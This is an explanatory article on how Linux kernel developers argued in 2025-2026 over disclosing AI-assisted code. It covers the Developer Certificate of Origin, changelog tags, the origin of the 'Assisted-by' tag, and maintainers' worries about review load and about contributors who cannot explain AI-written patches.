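# How Linux kernel developers argued their way to the April 2026 rules on AI-assisted code

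## How a change gets into the Linux kernel and who answers for it

In mid-2025 the developers of the Linux kernel, the program that controls the hardware in every Linux machine, began arguing over whether, and on what terms, to accept code written with AI tools. The argument led to two documents: guidelines for content generated by any tool, and instructions for AI coding assistants, which shipped with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, as It's FOSS reported in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). In October 2026 maintainers decided to drop the disclosure line that the new rules had called for.

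Linus Torvalds started the kernel in 1991 and still makes the final decision on what goes into it. About 2,000 developers contribute each year, working mostly by email. To change something, a developer sends a patch, which lists the lines of code to remove and add, with an explanation. The kernel is divided into subsystems, such as networking and memory management, and most have a maintainer who decides which patches to accept.

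### From an email to a release

Sasha Levin's *tracing* patch (2025) is a small example. Tracing is the part of the kernel that records what a running system does, so that developers can find faults and measure speed. In one tracing file, the patch replaced a hand-built hash table (a structure for looking things up quickly) with the kernel's standard version, adding 7 lines and removing 12. The patch also set off the argument over AI-assisted code. In June 2025 Levin gave a conference talk, reported in Corbet's *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (2025), and it came out that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, had written the code.

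Levin emailed the first version on March 19, 2025. At this stage anyone on the relevant mailing list can reply with objections, and the author has to answer them or send a better version. Steven Rostedt, the tracing maintainer, picked up Levin's patch as the fifth in a batch of ten. The patch conflicted with other changes to the same file, so he asked Levin to redo it against the newer code. Levin sent a second version on March 23, which Rostedt accepted.

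A maintainer accepts a patch by adding it to their own copy of the source code, known as a tree. Another tree, linux-next, combines the subsystem trees so that developers can find conflicts early. Only Torvalds can merge changes into the main tree. Every two or three months he opens a "merge window" of about two weeks, when maintainers ask him to pull in the changes they have collected. Rostedt's *ftrace* pull request (2025), sent on March 25, contained a set of tracing changes for Linux 6.15. After the window closes, Torvalds accepts almost nothing but fixes for six to ten weeks. He releases a test version about once a week and publishes the numbered release when the list of known bugs is short enough.

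Torvalds does not read most of what he merges. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, he himself chose only 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38. He relied on his maintainers for the rest, and they rely on the developers who send them patches. Kernel developers call this the chain of trust. As a result, a subsystem maintainer and perhaps one or two reviewers may be the only people who look closely at a patch before it reaches millions of machines.

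### What the record keeps

Every patch carries a changelog, which explains what the change does and why. The changelog for the hash table patch appears below, with the explanation shortened and the addresses left out. The part of Levin's email that did not go into the record follows it.

```
STORED PERMANENTLY WITH THE CODE

  tracing: Use hashtable.h for event_hash

  (three short paragraphs: what changes, and why)

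  Link: (the email of March 23)
  Link: (the email of March 19)
  Signed-off-by: Sasha Levin
  Signed-off-by: Steven Rostedt (Google)

FOR REVIEWERS ONLY

  ---
  1 file changed, 7 insertions(+), 12 deletions(-)
  base-commit: (the version of the source the patch fits)
```

A line of three hyphens marks the end of the changelog. When a maintainer applies the patch, the software changes the code, keeps the text above that line, and discards the notes below it. Developers use the space below for remarks that matter only during review, such as what they changed since the previous version. A developer who sends several related patches usually introduces them with a cover letter. The Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches* warns that this text does not enter the changelogs either.

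Public archives keep the emails containing both kinds of note, and the "Link:" lines in the sample lead back to those emails. But someone who reads the code's history five years later to find the origin of a bug sees the changelog and has to search for the rest. Developers later disagreed over which of these places, if any, should record the use of AI.

The standard lines at the end of a changelog are called tags. A tag that records someone's contribution consists of a label followed by the person's full name and email address.

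| Tag | What the named person did |
|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | Wrote the patch or passed it on, and certified the right to do so |
| Co-developed-by | Wrote part of the patch; that person's own sign-off must follow |
| Reviewed-by | Carried out a technical review and found the patch fit to merge |
| Acked-by | Approved the patch less formally, often as maintainer of the affected code |
| Tested-by | Ran the patch and found that it worked |
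| Reported-by | Reported the bug that the patch fixes |

The Assisted-by tag of April 2026 broke with this form, since it named a tool.

None of these people guarantees the code. Under the terms in the Linux kernel documentation, a reviewer who offers a Reviewed-by tag states that the patch is worthwhile and has no known problems that should keep it out, but gives no warranty that it will do what its author intends. The tags also serve as credit and determine who may vote in the community's one regular election.

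### Signed-off-by and the SCO dispute

Only Signed-off-by is compulsory, and it exists because of a lawsuit. In 2003 the SCO Group, a company that claimed rights in the older operating system Unix, sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put code into Linux in breach of its license agreements. SCO then wrote to several hundred companies that used Linux, warning that it might sue them unless they bought licenses, and it did sue the carmaker DaimlerChrysler and the parts supplier AutoZone, according to the Taipei Times (2004). The campaign eventually failed. A federal judge ruled in 2007 that Novell, not SCO, owned the Unix copyrights, and the case against IBM ended in 2021 with a $14.25 million settlement.

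In 2004, though, kernel developers had to answer the accusations, and their records were poor. Torvalds (2004), in *Linus on documenting patch provenance*, complained that they had been searching mailing-list archives from 1992 to show where old code came from. He joked that the best evidence that one file was original work was how bad the bugs in its first version had been. He proposed that everyone who wrote a patch or passed it along should add a line with their name, which would stand for a short statement, the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). He sent the proposal on a Saturday night. By Monday he and Andrew Morton, who maintained the current kernel series with him, had announced it as the new procedure, as eWeek reported in *Torvalds Changes How Code Can Be Contributed to Linux* (2004).

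The current text has four clauses. Any one of the first three is enough, and the contributor need not say which one applies; the fourth applies to everybody. In plain words:

- **(a)** I created this contribution, wholly or partly, and I have the right to submit it under the open source license that the file names.
- **(b)** It builds on earlier work. As far as I know, that work has a suitable open source license, which allows me to submit it with changes under the same license.
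- **(c)** Someone who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave it to me directly, and I have not changed it.
- **(d)** I understand that the project and my contribution are public, and that the record of it, including my name, will be kept indefinitely and may be passed on.

Clause (c) lets a maintainer sign for a patch without having written any of it. A maintainer who edits the patch needs (a) or (b) instead. One of the main objections in 2025 was that a person might not be able to honestly certify (a), (b) or (c) for code that an AI model produced.

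The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* describes the DCO as a one-way assertion by the contributor, not a contract or a license. Some other projects ask for more. The Free Software Foundation, for example, has had contributors sign over their copyright and has asked their employers to disclaim any rights in the work. Kernel contributors keep their copyright. In a comment beneath Torvalds's proposal, Jonathan Corbet, editor of LWN.net, a news site that covers kernel development closely, said this was a deliberate choice because it prevents anyone from later forcing a different license on the kernel.

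Torvalds wanted the new line to record the route a patch had taken, for practical as well as legal reasons. When a bug turned up, he wrote, he wanted to see the maintainer's name, since the original author might be a stranger who was long gone. He did not think the line would prove who wrote what. A false sign-off can get through, and no one at the project checks the claim behind it, but the project does get a named person at each step it can go back to with questions.

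### Why reviewers' time is scarce

A typical release in the 5.x series, which began in 2019, contained about 13,000 changes. Over a cycle of nine or ten weeks, that is roughly 200 a day, excluding patches that were not accepted. The main mailing list can carry 500 messages a day. Most maintainers have day jobs in which other people's patches may not come first.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* calls review "a tiring and time-consuming process" and says reviewers sometimes get grumpy. Contributors are told to expect to wait two or three weeks for comments and to send no more than 15 or so patches at a time. A patch that ignores the basic style rules will probably be rejected before anyone reads it.

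Trivial patches were a nuisance well before AI. Newcomers often start by correcting spelling or small points of style, and the documentation discourages this because the noise distracts everybody else. Each such patch takes a minute to write, but a maintainer still has to open it, check it and answer for it. A tool that makes patches easier to write therefore does nothing to relieve the shortage of people to review them, and may make it worse. willy (2025) wrote in *Practical use of LLMs*, a comment on LWN.net, that the kernel's problem "is not that we have too few patches to review!"

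### Coccinelle and checkpatch

Kernel developers used programs to write and check code long before LLMs, and both sides of the AI debate refer to these tools. Coccinelle is the usual comparison. A developer writes a rule that describes a pattern in C code and its replacement, and Coccinelle rewrites every match in the source. One well-known kind of rule finds code that allocates memory and then fills it with zeros in a separate step, and replaces both steps with a single function call. A rule of a few lines can change hundreds of files.

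Developers can get such a rule wrong, and it then repeats the mistake everywhere it is applied. But a reviewer can read the rule, which developers often paste into the changelog, and can run it again and get the same result. Checking the rule and a sample of its output therefore replaces much of the line-by-line review. An LLM takes a request in ordinary language and may produce different code from the same request the next time. No short rule accounts for the result, so the reviewer has to read the code. This difference matters less when a developer uses an LLM for a ten-line change and understands all ten lines.

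Checkpatch is a script that contributors run on their own patches before sending them. It flags departures from the kernel's style at three levels, from things that are very likely wrong to things that need some thought. According to the documentation, contributors should treat it as a guide and leave the code alone where acting on a flag would make it worse.

### The Technical Advisory Board and the Maintainers Summit

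The kernel has very little governance for a project of its size. Torvalds can refuse any patch, and each maintainer can refuse patches to their own subsystem, but no group is responsible for making rules for the whole project. When a question affects everyone, as AI did, two groups tend to take it up.

The Technical Advisory Board (TAB) dates from 2006. It formally advises what is now the Linux Foundation, the organization that pays Torvalds's salary and runs the kernel's servers, and it holds a seat on the foundation's board of directors. Its ten members serve two-year terms, with half of them elected each year. In the 2025 election, anyone could vote if at least three recent changes in a released kernel listed their address in a Signed-off-by, Reviewed-by or similar tag (Ojeda, 2025, *2025 LF Technical Advisory Board election*). Levin, Rostedt and Corbet were all members at the time.

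Corbet (2025), who was leaving the board after 18 years, wrote in *An open seat on the TAB* that it has "almost no power at all" and cannot compel anybody to do anything. Yet he also described it as a sort of governing board for a community that has none, and gave the policy on machine-generated contributions as a recent example of its work. The board relies on its members' standing to persuade people. *TAB AMA* (2024), the Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's slides for a question session, describes the board's influence as the pooled influence of its members.

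The Maintainers Summit is a yearly, invitation-only meeting about how kernel development should work. In *Maintainers Summit 2025 Call for Topics*, Ts'o (2025) announced that year's meeting for December 10 in Tokyo, with 30 invitees and a handful of sponsored attendees. Torvalds drew up a list of names for the program committee to consider, and anyone who suggested a topic could also be considered. The summit has no formal authority over developers who don't attend. But it brings Torvalds together with many of the maintainers who would have to apply any new rule to incoming patches, and an agreement there is about as close to a decision as the project gets. When Levin later added the instructions for AI assistants to the kernel's documentation, he cited "the consensus reached at the 2025 Maintainers Summit" in the changelog as his authority.

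## June to August 2025: an undisclosed AI-written patch and the first proposals

Levin gave his talk at the Open Source Summit North America. He helps maintain the stable kernels, which are older releases that still receive fixes, and he spoke mostly about using LLMs for that work. According to Corbet, the work means looking through about 100 patches a day to find the five or ten that an older release also needs. Levin's program AUTOSEL uses LLMs to find these patches, not to write kernel code. It runs each patch through several LLMs and passes it to the human maintainers if enough of them select it.

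But Levin also showed the hash table patch, which had gone into Linux 6.15 under his name. An LLM had written all of it, including the changelog, and he had reviewed and tested it. He thought LLMs did well on small, well-defined tasks like this one but could not write a new device driver. They also helped with changelogs, which developers whose first language is not English often find harder to write than the code. His second example was git-resolve, a script in Linux 6.16 that finds the change a developer means when the identifier is ambiguous or wrong. The LLM had included tests and documentation, which scripts in that part of the kernel seldom have.

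Levin compared LLMs to compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. Programmers once wrote in assembly language and chose which processor register would hold each value. Some sneered at compiled languages and said that real developers did this by hand, but most eventually switched and got more done. Levin saw LLMs as the next step. The comparison works better for productivity than for checking, because developers rarely need to read a compiler's output, but somebody has to read an LLM's code.

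Tim Bird, in the audience, asked whether people might trust the output too much. Levin agreed that LLMs can be wrong, and added that people often are too. When asked about licensing, he said he had not really thought about it and assumed he was free to use the code.

### The mistake in the patch

A hash table spreads its entries over a fixed number of slots. The old tracing code gave that number directly, as 128, with a comment warning that it had to be a power of 2. The kernel's standard hash table takes the exponent instead, so the LLM correctly changed 128 to 7 (2^7 = 128). Keeping 128 would have specified 2^128 slots. The LLM also removed a step that trimmed each hash value to fit the table, which the standard version made unnecessary. Levin presented both changes as signs that the code was correct and efficient.

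These are the lines that define the table, before and after:

```
BEFORE
  /* must be a power of 2 */
  #define EVENT_HASHSIZE 128
  static struct hlist_head event_hash[EVENT_HASHSIZE] __read_mostly;

AFTER
  /* 2^7 = 128 */
  #define EVENT_HASH_BITS 7
  static DEFINE_HASHTABLE(event_hash, EVENT_HASH_BITS);
```

The mistake is the missing `__read_mostly`. This marker groups a variable in memory with others that the kernel reads often and seldom changes. Processors fetch memory in small blocks, and when one processor changes a value, the others have to reload the whole block, so keeping rarely changed data away from frequently changed data avoids needless reloads. Another kernel macro, `DEFINE_READ_MOSTLY_HASHTABLE`, would have preserved the marker. A reader called adobriyan spotted the loss within hours of Corbet's article. In a comment headed "ReviewGPT", he gave Levin a series of orders,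 as if prompting a chatbot.

The marker affects only speed, and it makes little difference here. Another reader, comex, pointed out that dropping it might even be an improvement, because newer kernel guidance reserves it for tightly packed data and the hash table is large and sparse. But the changelog did not mention the change, which suggests that nobody intended it.

Rostedt, the maintainer who had accepted the patch, learned from the article that an LLM had written it. In a comment three days later, he recalled that the patch had looked like the output of a script, perhaps a new analysis tool, and that he had thought of asking. He said he missed the lost marker because he believed Levin had written the code and would not have removed the marker without saying so. He added that he would have looked harder and caught it if he had known about the LLM.

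Levin replied that he had missed it too, although he wrote the standard hash table that the patch switched to. He added that he was not surprised that LWN's readers were arguing over something so small. He said that perhaps there should be a tag for patches made with tools, but developers had sent in patches generated by checkpatch and Coccinelle for over a decade, "so why start now?" Rostedt answered that developers state the origin of those patches in the changelogs, and that when he uses Coccinelle himself, he includes the rule he gave it. He called the missing marker a red herring and said the real issue was transparency.

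It is impossible to know whether Rostedt would have caught the mistake if he had known that an AI wrote the code, since Levin knew and still missed it. But Rostedt explained specifically that he had filled a gap in the changelog with what he knew about Levin, who had sent the patch but not written the code.

### Gilbert's "Generated-by" tag

Rostedt raised the matter at a meeting of the Technical Advisory Board and suggested a new tag for any tool that had done non-trivial work on a patch. The first public proposal came from someone else. On July 24, after a discussion on social media, David Alan Gilbert's *docs* patch (2025) offered 12 lines for the kernel's instructions on submitting patches. If an automated system had generated "a substantial part of the patch", whether code or text, the developer would have to add a line such as this to the changelog:

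```
Generated-by: Example Tool 2.3
```

Developers would also include the prompt where possible, so that others could learn what worked. The rule covered Coccinelle as well as LLMs. Gilbert deliberately took no position on whether using such tools was a good idea, and he did not try to define "substantial".

Kees Cook, a developer who works on the kernel's security, asked what anyone would do with the tag. Gilbert gave six reasons:

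- Some people worry about copyright and other problems with AI, so the project should be able to trace its use.
- Teams that build good tools deserve credit, and a standard tag makes the credit easier to see.
- Some people send AI-written patches without saying so and without checking them carefully. A duty to record the tool might at least get them to admit using it.
- The first and third reasons apply only to AI, but requiring the tag for every tool that generates code seemed a reasonable place to draw the line.
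- If a tool turned out to be bad at one kind of check, developers could find the patches it had produced.
- Some large open source projects forbid AI-generated code. They could get into difficulties by importing kernel code that an AI had written, even if the license allowed it.

### Levin's files for coding assistants

Levin posted his own proposal the next day. Coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor can read standing instructions from a file in a project's main directory, but each product expects a different file name. Levin's *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel* (2025) added links under seven of these names, from `CLAUDE.md` to `.cursorrules`, to a single 71-line document. Each of these products would then load the same rules on coding style, licensing, the development process and disclosure.

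To demonstrate, Levin asked Claude whether it had to attribute its changes. The reply was that it had to add a Co-developed-by tag and must leave Signed-off-by to the human developer. He then told it, in a one-line command, to correct "dont" to "don't" in a file about power management and commit the result. Claude produced a complete patch, which Levin posted without editing. Its changelog contained this line:

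```
Co-developed-by: Claude claude-opus-4-20250514
```

The demonstration puzzled Mario Limonciello, another developer. He knew AI as a source of suggestions inside an editor, long before there was anything to commit, and asked whether people really had an assistant write a whole patch. Cook said he did. He compared the assistant to an intern "who reads VERY quickly, but forgets things regularly" and said it still needed a lot of hand-holding. He had been trying it on smaller jobs and was rarely happy with the changelogs it wrote. Mauro Carvalho Chehab objected to the tag in Levin's example because, he wrote, the LLM had not developed anything and had only done what a spellchecker does.

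That first version was a request for comments. Two days later, on July 27, Levin sent *Add agent coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel* (2025), four patches intended for merging. They kept the seven links but split the rules into several files. One file pointed assistants to the kernel's existing guides, and another set style rules, such as a limit of 80 characters per line.

The fourth patch, Levin's *agents* (2025), dealt with legal requirements. Assistants were not to add a Signed-off-by line for themselves, because that line is a human developer's legal certification. They had to add a Co-developed-by tag with their name, model and version. Levin put the tag on this patch too, naming Claude, and called it the first test of the scheme.

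Levin (2025) replied to a colleague the next day that, for the moment, he would trust an LLM only with mechanical changes and writing tests.

### Tag, changelog or cover letter

Both proposals put a tag in the permanent record. Other developers wanted to keep the information somewhere else, or in a looser form.

| Where to disclose the tool | Who favoured it in July 2025 | Part of the code's history? |
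|---|---|---|
| A tag in the changelog | Gilbert, Levin, Rostedt; Cook after changing his mind | Yes |
| Ordinary text in the changelog | Cook at first; Pinchart, who left open the question of a tag | Yes |
| A note below the three hyphens | Kicinski | No |
| The cover letter | Ryabitsev | No |

Konstantin Ryabitsev, who looks after the kernel's servers and mailing lists, was the first to answer Gilbert. He wrote that the kernel already accepted plenty of automatically generated material, including formatted code and tests, and had never required a label for it. He added that a tool's name gives little information about how someone used it. He preferred a sentence or two in the cover letter, and gave a made-up example for a series that an LLM had partly generated and its author had then heavily modified. If people wanted to search for such cases, the cover letter could end with a standard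 line that the public email archives could index.

Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, made a similar objection to Levin's first series. He wanted the tag below the three hyphens because it mattered only while people were reviewing the patch. After that, he argued, naming "Corp XYZ's Banana AI" as the source of the code was "just free advertising". Rostedt asked how this differed from developers using company email addresses. His own sign-off includes "(Google)" to show who pays him. Kicinski replied that his main point was that the information had no proven use. Anyone who needed it later could follow the "Link:" line in the changelog back to the email, he said, and kernel developers had never felt the need to record the exact version of every checking tool.

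Rostedt did see a use for a tag. If the same kind of bug kept appearing in code from several developers who relied on the same assistant, others could use the tag to find everything that assistant had helped write and check it for the same fault. Dan Williams of Intel took this as an attempt to shift blame, and answered that the author who signed off was responsible for the patch. Rostedt replied that he wanted to track down a faulty tool, and that the developer would remain responsible. Levin agreed on the developer's responsibility, and wanted to avoid the excuse "it wasn't me, it was the AI!"

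Cook changed his mind about a standard tag during the argument. On July 24 he had seen no benefit in one, because he could not think of any software that would read it. He suggested instead that everybody describe their tools in the changelog, as the kernel's guidelines for academic researchers already advised. But Rostedt's point about bugs reminded him of security audits in which he had needed to find every change by a particular set of authors. If he ever had to do that for an AI assistant, he wrote, also having to search the email archives would be possible but "very annoying".

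Williams suggested that an annoying search was a good job for an AI. He also doubted that a short tag would be enough. People can fine-tune a model and prompt it very differently, so two patches tagged with the same model name may have little in common. That weakens Rostedt's plan for spotting patterns, although a rough list of suspect patches would still be shorter than the whole history.

Laurent Pinchart, who has long worked on the kernel's camera support, argued for putting the information in each patch, because a series may mix patches made by a tool with patches written by a person. He said it would help reviewers, who look for different mistakes when they know that Coccinelle produced a patch, and that a record for each change would extend the paper trail on copyright that Signed-off-by provides. But he thought it was too early to standardize the form, because that should depend on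 which problems the project wanted to solve, and he saw no consensus on those yet.

A note anywhere in Levin's email would have dealt with Rostedt's original complaint about the hash table patch, even if the note disappeared when he applied the patch. Only later uses of the information, such as hunting for bugs, security audits and copyright claims, call for a permanent record. In July 2025 nobody named a case in which the project had needed one, so Kicinski had a point. But nobody can add the tags retroactively once the need arises. By August 7, Corbet (2025) judged in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that most opinion favoured including the information in the patch itself.

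### Where a tool's help begins to count

Gilbert's proposal also started an argument about which tools to disclose. Levin asked about compilers, whose warnings can lead a developer to fix a serious bug. He suggested listing every tool and its version after the sign-off, in a shorthand that software could fill in. In his sample line, the AI tool Claude Code was the last of four entries, after a compiler and two other ordinary programs. Such a list might show, for instance, that an author missed a warning because their compiler was too old to give it.

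Gilbert replied that finding a problem and writing code were separate things, and that he was mostly concerned with tools that wrote code. Levin answered with an example from "cargo clippy", a program that checks code in the Rust language for common faults. It had flagged a line in one of his programs that printed a message, because the line named a variable separately when it could have put the name inside the text. Below the warning, clippy printed the corrected line. Shortened, the change looked like this:

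```
- debug!("git sha {} could not be validated...", git_sha);
+ debug!("git sha {git_sha} could not be validated...");
```

So clippy had found the problem and written the fix. This raised the question of whether Levin should credit it in the changelog, and whether the answer would change if he ran "cargo clippy --fix", which makes the change without further typing. The resulting code is identical, so a rule based on who wrote the line would treat the two cases differently only because a person copied the text in one of them.

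Gilbert admitted that this was fuzzy and suggested three levels: Reported-by for a tool that only gave a warning, Suggested-by for one that proposed a small improvement, and Co-authored-by for one that wrote code from "more abstract instructions". He put clippy at the middle level but was unsure about its "--fix" option. He thought the tag should depend on how much the tool had originated, not on whether it was an LLM. Pinchart replied that whether the tool was an LLM did matter for copyright, where the position was clear for tools that follow fixed rules and less clear for LLMs.

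Levin then described typing a comment and the start of a one-line definition, and pressing tab so that GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant built into code editors, filled in the rest. Gilbert wrote "Heck, I don't know either!" about whether Levin's instruction was abstract.

Rostedt thought a line was worth drawing even if it was blurry. Copyright has the same problem, since no exact number of copied lines counts as infringement. He already credited the computer scientist Donald Knuth when he took an algorithm from one of Knuth's books, and he would credit an AI the same way. He saw finding a bug or a formatting fault as different from coming up with an algorithm. Yet he also wanted disclosure of trivial changes if the tool had done most of the work. These two tests conflict for "cargo clippy --fix", which comes up with no algorithm but does all the work.

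Levin insisted that he was arguing for more disclosure, not less. He thought any threshold for disclosure would be vague and would go out of date as the tools changed. That is a good argument against setting a precise one, but if developers list every tool, a reviewer who wants to know whether an LLM wrote the code gains little from the compilers on the list.

Many real cases fall between completing a line and writing a whole patch from a vague request. Cook (2025) described one on July 30. He had pointed an LLM to the documentation for KUnit, the kernel's system for small automated tests, and explained the code he wanted to test. The LLM then wrote the tests, ran them and adjusted them. When Corbet summed up the discussion a week later, the developers had not agreed on where disclosure should start.

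### The origin of "Assisted-by"

Rostedt had suggested crediting an AI as if it were another developer. The kernel's tag for a second developer, Co-developed-by, required that developer to sign off too. Before Levin posted his series, Cook saw that using the tag for an LLM would imply a certification the LLM could not give. Levin's instructions adopted the tag anyway but forbade the accompanying sign-off. He later said that the tag had not been his idea, but that most people had seemed content with it.

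Levin soon tried it on a real fix. His *mm/userfaultfd* patch (2025), sent on July 31, corrected code that released two pieces of temporarily mapped memory in the wrong order. The changelog listed Claude as co-developer. Andrew Morton, who collects the kernel's memory management patches, replied, "Well this is innovative," and asked where Claude's Signed-off-by was. Levin explained that an AI cannot legally sign off. Morton said he would support a new tag, but he also wanted the changelog to include a paragraph on how the developer had used the AI, at least until everyone was familiar with such tools.

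David Hildenbrand, another memory management developer, suggested the name, "Assisted-by", which he preferred to Generated-by and Co-developed-by. He had seen it used at Avocado, an open source project that makes automated testing software, and linked to Avocado's *Policy for AI-Generated Code*. Corbet noted that Ryabitsev made the same suggestion. The term suits a patch on which a person has done much of the work, and it doesn't lead people to expect a second sign-off.

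Levin switched to it in the next version of his series, *Add unified configuration for coding agents*, on August 9. His example read:

```
Assisted-by: Claude-claude-3-opus-20240229 checkpatch
```

The tag named checkpatch beside the LLM, so it could cover ordinary tools too. The prompt that Gilbert had wanted in the changelog was missing. Cook had logged his prompts in one of his own patches, but Levin saw little value in doing so except as a demonstration, because nobody could reproduce the result from the prompts. Morton still had to decide what to do with the userfaultfd patch. On August 20 he complained that the wider discussion was "as beer-addled as one would expect" and supposed that "for now we can welcome Claude to the kernel development team". Levin replied the next day and offered to resend the patch with the new tag.

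### A policy for people first

Other developers thought this was happening in the wrong order. Vlastimil Babka (2025), who maintains part of the memory management code, replied on July 28 that Levin's four patches were "somewhat premature" because the kernel first needed a clear policy on LLMs for humans to follow. He had been shocked to learn about the hash table patch. He assumed that newcomers were already sending in AI-written code without saying so, but he had not expected it from such an experienced developer.

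Babka also noticed that the disclosure rule was in the instructions for the LLM, and that users had no instructions to check whether the LLM had added the tag. He feared that merging the files alone would suggest that the kernel now accepted AI-written contributions and that developers could leave everything else to the configuration. He wanted the policy to settle the copyright questions too.

Hildenbrand (2025) agreed. He feared that people would send large amounts of code they could not explain, and he wanted a plain warning that those who submitted AI-generated code without fully understanding it were "going to have a real bad time around here". Al Viro (2025), one of the kernel's most senior developers, responded to a list of requirements for assistants by adding that somebody must be able to answer questions about any given patch. A configuration file cannot ensure this, because meeting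 this requirement depends on the person who sends the patch.

Lorenzo Stoakes, also from memory management, worried about how the change would look from outside and predicted headlines amounting to "Linux kernel welcomes AI patches" (Stoakes, 2025). He copied Torvalds into his reply. Levin had asked for comments on a Friday and sent a version ready for merging that Sunday, which Stoakes thought far too quick for something people would take as official policy. He also thought that adding files for particular commercial products could look like an endorsement of them. He asked for an official policy document, and for a discussion at the Maintainers Summit before anything was merged.

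Greg Kroah-Hartman, who leads work on the stable kernels, answered that Rostedt was already working on a document and that discussing it at the summit sounded reasonable. He and Cook also thought that assistants should need only good documentation written for people. Stoakes (2025) welcomed the news and added that maintainers should have to opt in before anyone sent them AI-written patches. Levin, quoted in Stoakes's next message (2025), said that he wanted assistants to follow the kernel's existing rules and was not trying to create a new policy.

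By July 30 they were arguing about what those rules allowed. Rostedt said he had told the board that people could submit AI-written patches if they disclosed it, and that maintainers could refuse them. Levin (2025) replied that a maintainer could already refuse any patch, and suggested that each subsystem display a traffic-light setting. Green would mean that patches from any source were welcome. Yellow would mean that newcomers to the subsystem who used tools should first get a review from a trusted developer. The last setting would bar tool-generated patches unless the maintainer had agreed beforehand.

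Stoakes liked the idea, provided that every subsystem started on red. Levin refused, arguing that the kernel currently allowed contributions made with tools and that at least a majority of maintainers would have to agree to reverse that. Stoakes (2025) called this "totally crazy". He said Levin was relying on general Linux Foundation guidance that most maintainers had never heard of and that let individual projects set their own rules. Because maintainers like himself would have to deal with the consequences, Stoakes argued that the summit should choose between opting in and opting out, and announce the choice clearly.

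Each of them treated his own preference as the default. Levin was right that no rule forbade AI-written patches, but that did not show that maintainers had agreed to accept them. Rostedt had accepted one without knowing that AI had written it.

The August 9 version of Levin's series moved the rules into the kernel's README file, which listed assistants as one group of readers alongside developers, researchers and maintainers. The series still included files for individual commercial products. By then the organizers of the Maintainers Summit had called for topics, and Corbet reported that Stoakes and Jiri Kosina had each suggested AI tools as a topic almost at once.

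## The objections about code quality and reviewers' time

Stoakes wanted maintainers to opt in because he expected AI to bring them more bad patches than they could handle. Other developers shared the worry, and in the second half of 2025 they made four claims. An LLM takes seconds to write a patch that takes hours to review. The person who sends the patch may not understand it. LLMs make different mistakes from people, so reviewers who have learned to spot human mistakes may miss those an LLM makes. And unlike a newcomer, a model doesn't learn from a reviewer's corrections.

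### Seconds to write, hours to review

A reviewer has to work out what the surrounding code relies on, such as which locks must be held when a function is called, so checking a ten-line change can mean reading several hundred lines. LLMs reduce the effort of writing patches, which used to limit how many each person could send.

Babka, Hildenbrand and Stoakes, who pressed this point, all work on memory management and already had plenty to read. *Learning From Developers* (2026), a study of kernel patch review, counted 386,535 messages in that subsystem's discussions from 2015 to November 2025, or about 100 a day. Hildenbrand argued that developers could not complain of overload while encouraging people to "bombard us with even more of that stuff". Corbet, who reported the remark in August 2025, thought a tenfold increase in low-quality patches would not be surprising, and Kroah-Hartman said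 the increase had already begun. But Corbet wrote in the same article that no flood of carelessly generated memory management patches had yet arrived. Corbet and Kroah-Hartman could both be right, since subsystems differ, but neither gave figures.

After a draft of the tool guidelines appeared, Stoakes wrote as ljs on a social media server for kernel developers that the headlines he had predicted would "inevitably lead to a sea of AI slop", meaning low-quality, machine-generated submissions that the sender does not understand. The headlines came in April 2026. It is harder to say whether they brought in many patches, because the tools were improving at the same time.

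QEMU, an open source program that emulates computers and runs virtual machines, had no such publicity because it still refused AI-written code. Its bug reports rose sharply anyway from about March 2026. Alex Bennée (2026) described the rise in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* and connected it with models that had become better at finding security faults. QEMU did allow AI in bug reports, so its experience does not prove Stoakes wrong about patches.

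One of those reports was nearly 4,000 words long and included a test program. It concerned migration, in which QEMU moves a running virtual machine to another computer. After reading for a while, Bennée worked out that the receiving program may stop if someone tampers with the data on the way. He still could not tell whether this was serious, and thought a migration expert would have to decide. The sender's AI had supplied the detail that developers usually ask for, but reading it took up their time.

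The argument about time drew two replies. In a comment on Corbet's article, a reader called wtarreau pointed out that an LLM can catch the mistakes a first review usually finds, so a patch needs fewer rounds of review. Developers were also trying out AI as a reviewer, which the Maintainers Summit discussed in December. Both uses can save time, but the first depends on authors checking their patches before sending them, and wtarreau expected "more clueless people" to sign off on patches they had not understood.

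Paolo Bonzini took the argument further in his *docs/devel* patch (2026), which proposed changing QEMU's policy on AI. He wrote that AI reduces the effort of producing a patch and may increase the effort of reviewing one, because a reviewer "can no longer assume that the submitter has reasoned through every line". Rostedt had made this same assumption about the hash table patch. Reviewers rely on it every day, and without it they have to check things they would otherwise take on trust.

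### Senders who cannot explain their patches

Viro called LLMs "a force multiplier" for developers who had for years sent in machine-generated patches without understanding them. Hildenbrand worried about reviewing LLM-written patches. He expected that contributors who could not answer his questions would paste them into the tool that had written the code. The reviewer would then in effect be prompting a chatbot by email through the contributor.

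Levin answered that "AI doesn't send patches on its own - humans do", and that the sender was responsible for the contents. Rostedt suggested writing down that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it. This would give maintainers a rule to point to when refusing a patch. Corbet doubted that the rule would reduce the number of patches, since maintainers had long dealt with contributors who did not know what they were doing.

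In a 2026 post, when the rules on Assisted-by were still new, Corbet described a newcomer who had sent a large set of machine-generated patches to fill gaps in the memory management documentation. Reviewers asked some sharp questions, and the newcomer never replied. Corbet argued that someone who had written that many pages by hand would have at least tried to defend them. He saw part of the review process as an "are you serious?" test of whether the author is likely to stay and repair the code later, and the effort of writing used to be part of that test.

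He had also heard of maintainers who found themselves talking to a chatbot through a contributor, as Hildenbrand had feared, but as far as he knew it had not happened to him. Someone who replied to his post said it had happened to them on a different project. These accounts are anecdotal, and human newcomers also give up after a hard review, but the accounts do show that Hildenbrand had described a real situation.

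### Whether AI makes different mistakes

Reviewers do not examine every line with equal care. From experience, they look for the mistakes people tend to make, such as copying a block of code and forgetting to change one name, or releasing a lock on the normal path but not when an error occurs. They also take clumsy code as a sign that its author may not understand the problem. LLMs can write tidy, conventional code based on a serious misunderstanding, so a reviewer who relies on these signs may check it less carefully than it needs.

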